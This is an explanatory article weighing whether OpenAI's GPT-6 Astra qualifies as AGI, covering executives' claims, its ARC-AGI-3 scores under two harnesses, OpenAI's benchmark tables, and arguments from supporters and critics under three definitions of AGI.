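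At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he replied, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there", as ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* also reported.

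Brockman qualified this a good deal. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked if this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had used the word "spiritual" to take back his own claim in February. Brockman was also vague about which system he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

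Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and mentioning the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention his March definition of AGI, which involved a billion-dollar company. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang had also recently told investors that AGI was a senseless goal because it had already arrived for certain tasks.

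The AGI Society compared the claims with the evidence on 10 September and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both claims therefore fail the first of the six questions for checking such statements. Both men also stood to gain from the claims. Nvidia sells the chips, and according to Information Age, OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so OpenAI could use it more freely.

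### Games without instructions

Brockman mainly cited the result on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's puzzles. The result is good evidence because an outside body ran the test and a large group of people had already taken it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details.

The player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. They have to try the controls, work out the rules, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games rely only on very basic notions, such as objects and space, so general knowledge is little help.

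ARC Prize measures *action efficiency* as well as success, by counting the moves a player makes. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 55 and 90 moves. The median, 40, is the human baseline for the level. A system that takes 20 moves has used half the baseline, while one that takes 400 may have got through by trying everything. The count covers only moves in the game, so it doesn't limit how long a model can think between them.

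About 500 members of the public set the baseline. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to try. This is a much better baseline than SimpleBench's nine people or the 10,000 who clicked an answer to the car wash question. It is also slightly stricter than "the median person", because each level's median includes only the people who finished that level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game does not mean that each participant solved every game they tried.

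### Why one model got two scores

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The model was the same, but it could remember much more with the second harness.

A model plays a game one request at a time. The harness sends it the state of the game, and the model replies with an action. ARC Prize's *Standard* harness gives the model all the information it needs, but the model keeps only the earlier thinking that it chose to write in its notes. Astra kept good notes in a compact shorthand it invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

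The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the memory features that a developer has built for its model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, a process called *compaction* condenses it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

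| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with its memory kept and reasoning set to "none" than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. So its main difficulty on the Standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out. On games it solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs took a little over a quarter as long as the Standard runs, which fits this explanation. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the fuller record of the conversation probably helps too.

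For comparing Astra with other companies' models, 62.7 per cent is the right figure, because the Standard harness is the same for every model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table that puts Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and mentions in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. If Opus 5 ran with the Standard harness, as the footnote implies, the fair comparison is 62.7 with 30.2 per cent, which still makes Astra's score about twice as high.

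The higher figure is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human participants could remember what they had tried a minute earlier, and customers who use Astra get its memory features too. Brockman argued in the Stratechery interview that it doesn't matter how a system remembers, whether through a scratchpad or otherwise, as long as it can learn and adapt. ARC Prize partly disagrees, since it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

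Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a harsher criticism, that Astra's records depend on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's account does not support this for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize attributes the difference to what the model keeps between requests, and OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target the test.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The 99.9 per cent figure comes from a different run, at high effort. ARC Prize says the low move counts surprised it, because it had expected even a system that solved the games to need much more trial and error than a person.

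ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. Unlike in running a shop, the rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra passed. The games also deliberately leave out everyday knowledge, so a perfect score is no evidence that Astra has it.

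### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI published many other results with the launch. These three are the most relevant to ordinary work:

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer tasks from many professions | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5, 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with several steps | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% |

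OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and says the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. It reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort. Taking the best of several runs tends to raise a model's score slightly, but OpenAI discloses the practice and applies it to every row.

The OSWorld figure needs more care because it is a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task that the system got right. A system that did three-quarters of every task and finished none would score 75 per cent. Astra certainly finished some tasks, but 72.6 per cent is not the share it finished. Partial credit is a reasonable way to track progress, but it is less useful to someone who needs a whole task done, such as submitting a form. The figure also comes from a subset of tasks that work without the internet, so it leaves out some of the difficulties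 that people deal with online.

The AGI Society reports that Astra scores 57.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. OpenAI's table lists another model at 65.0 per cent. In the same table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Astra. If Astra's general ability were enough to make it AGI, it would be hard to argue that Fable is not AGI too.

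OpenAI gives no human scores for any of these tests, so the percentages cannot show whether Astra works at human level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* says, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." But Astra scores 41.4 per cent at automating workflows, so it cannot yet do everything a person can do on a computer, unless people also score poorly on that test.

### Which tests did Astra take?

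The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It first conceded that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The evidence falls into three groups.

ARC-AGI-3 is the main test of Astra itself, and the only one in the society's summary for which the society credits an independent evaluation. OpenAI also reported its own results for Astra on computer use, programming, science and professional work.

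*Tests of earlier GPT models.* The society could list only earlier models' results for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Astra would probably do at least as well in conversation as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, given a good persona. But this is an inference, and the San Diego experiments showed that results depend heavily on the prompt.

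*Tests with no result for Astra.* The society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Several tests on its list need a body or a long period of observation. In the Coffee Test, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree alongside other students. In the Employment Test, it has to do jobs that people are paid to do. OpenAI published no robot results with the launch, and Astra had been out for a week.

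A missing result does not mean the system failed the test, and someone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks can ignore the coffee test. The tests of earning a degree or doing a job are harder to dismiss, because they would show whether the system could keep learning for months, which a game lasting a few minutes cannot show.

### Another model's mathematics

Within days of the claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. Many readers nevertheless took the announcement as further evidence that Astra was AGI. Independent mathematicians had not yet examined the result.

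The AGI Society therefore counts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, not of what Astra can do. As with Claude and Waymo's cars, the combined achievements of several systems don't show how general any one of them is. Similarly, another model's failures aren't evidence about Astra. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, for example, who had to "babysit" GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his music playlists.

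Astra does deserve credit for formalising the proof, and for two results of its own on prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce the figure to 186. It also improved one term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.

### The case for "yes"

Brockman's reasons at the briefing were that "these models" were solving mathematical problems that had been open for 100 years, and that people could also use them to speed up the economy and in their personal lives, as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported. This argument from breadth is fair, since earlier systems that excelled at mathematics could not also do everyday tasks such as filling in a tax return. But "these models" refers to more than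 one system, so the achievements may not all be Astra's, and a system can be useful without being broadly human-level. The personal examples were mostly demonstrations. In one, Astra took under three minutes to do a job search that OpenAI said would take a person five hours, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often the system fails.

Forrester, a company that advises businesses on technology, makes a more careful case. Its analysts dismissed Huang's post as closer to marketing than measurement, then reached the same conclusion using criteria they had published in August 2025. They define AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. They expected it to arrive in four stages, and they judge that Astra has reached the lowest:

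- *Tool-building* is here, because Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games.
- *Learning* is here, but only just, because what Astra learns is lost at the end of a session.
- *Collaboration* is weak. Astra can clarify a goal by asking questions, but it doesn't adapt to a person's preferences over months, as a colleague would.

Forrester deserves credit for writing down its standard a year before the result, which neither Brockman nor Huang did. Its verdict still has two problems. Forrester describes the libraries together with the 62.7 per cent from the Standard harness, but they come from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. ARC Prize warns that the PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools combined, and that the human players had no such help.

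The larger problem is the description of the first stage, in which a system works "within a specific domain under close supervision". Such a system does not have to be general or autonomous, although Forrester's own definition requires both, and many people would call it a good assistant rather than AGI. Forrester's "barely competent" AGI is a useful warning to managers that something has changed, but it falls far short of a capable adult who can move between kinds of work without supervision.

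### The case for "no"

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This prediction is testable, which makes it more useful than most comments on Astra, but he did not name such a failure. A single failure would not settle whether Astra is broadly human-level, because most adults also fail at something an eight-year-old can do, and a definition that requires "most" tasks allows a few failures. Walsh makes a stronger point when he says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems efficiently.

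Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objects to how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", but she notes that economic value depends partly on wages, laws and institutions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but not to answer "no". Someone can still judge Astra by a definition they have chosen and stated.

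Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus accepts that Astra has advanced in areas such as programming but thinks it falls short of the usual definitions, because nothing shows that it has the full range of abilities they require. He is right about the missing evidence, though his bet with Miles Brundage gives him a stake of his own.

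Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI" and has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do on his own, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a weak objection, because a system that could do everything an accomplished researcher does, but faster, would be well above human level by most definitions. The second is a real objection, though one person's impression is hard to score. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. His objection is to how a system became capable, so it matters for Chollet's idea of intelligence but hardly at all for a definition based on performance.

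Halperin suggests looking at financial markets. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by a percentage point, inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise by about as much. Astra's release had little effect on these rates. This shows that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon, but they could be wrong about the technology or expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

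### Everyday reasoning

None of the main launch figures measures common sense directly. OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps in its instructions, and that it asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. These are close to the skills the car wash question tests, but OpenAI gives only examples of them and no success rate.

Later evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the unverified SimpleBench score, which is about level with the human baseline, and the enthusiast's run through *Portal*. Nobody appears to have published Astra's results on paired questions like those about the car wash and the gift card, or a count of its errors in a working business.

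A tester could check this with 100 new pairs of questions, running each question ten times. That would require 2,000 short answers from Astra and a group of adults to answer the same questions once. It would cost a small fraction of the $18,817 spent on ARC Prize's best run.

### A verdict under three definitions

*High-level machine intelligence* requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Astra does not meet this definition. It cannot lay bricks, and it does not clearly outperform people at every task it can attempt. It is not always cheap either. ARC Prize's best run cost enough to pay people for more than 1,000 attempts at a game, even with a bonus for every attempt.

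*OpenAI's charter* requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and the published evidence does not show that Astra is one. Astra has no results for physical work, which is a large part of the economy. Even if only computer work counts, OpenAI has shown that Astra beats its predecessor, but not that it beats the people who do the work. It is also unclear whether Astra is autonomous enough, because OpenAI designed it to wait for the user before decisions with serious consequences. A judge would have to decide whether a system that could act alone, but is instructed not to, meets the condition.

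*Competent AGI*, in the Levels of AGI grid, requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks and to learn new ones. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar task within a session, at least when it can use its memory, and its results in mathematics are far above the median of any group of adults. But no one has compared it with skilled people on ordinary work, so the claim that it is a Competent AGI is plausible but unproven. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which experienced office workers have not taken under the same conditions. If they averaged 35 per cent, Astra's score would count in its favour, but if they averaged 80, it would be a clear failure.
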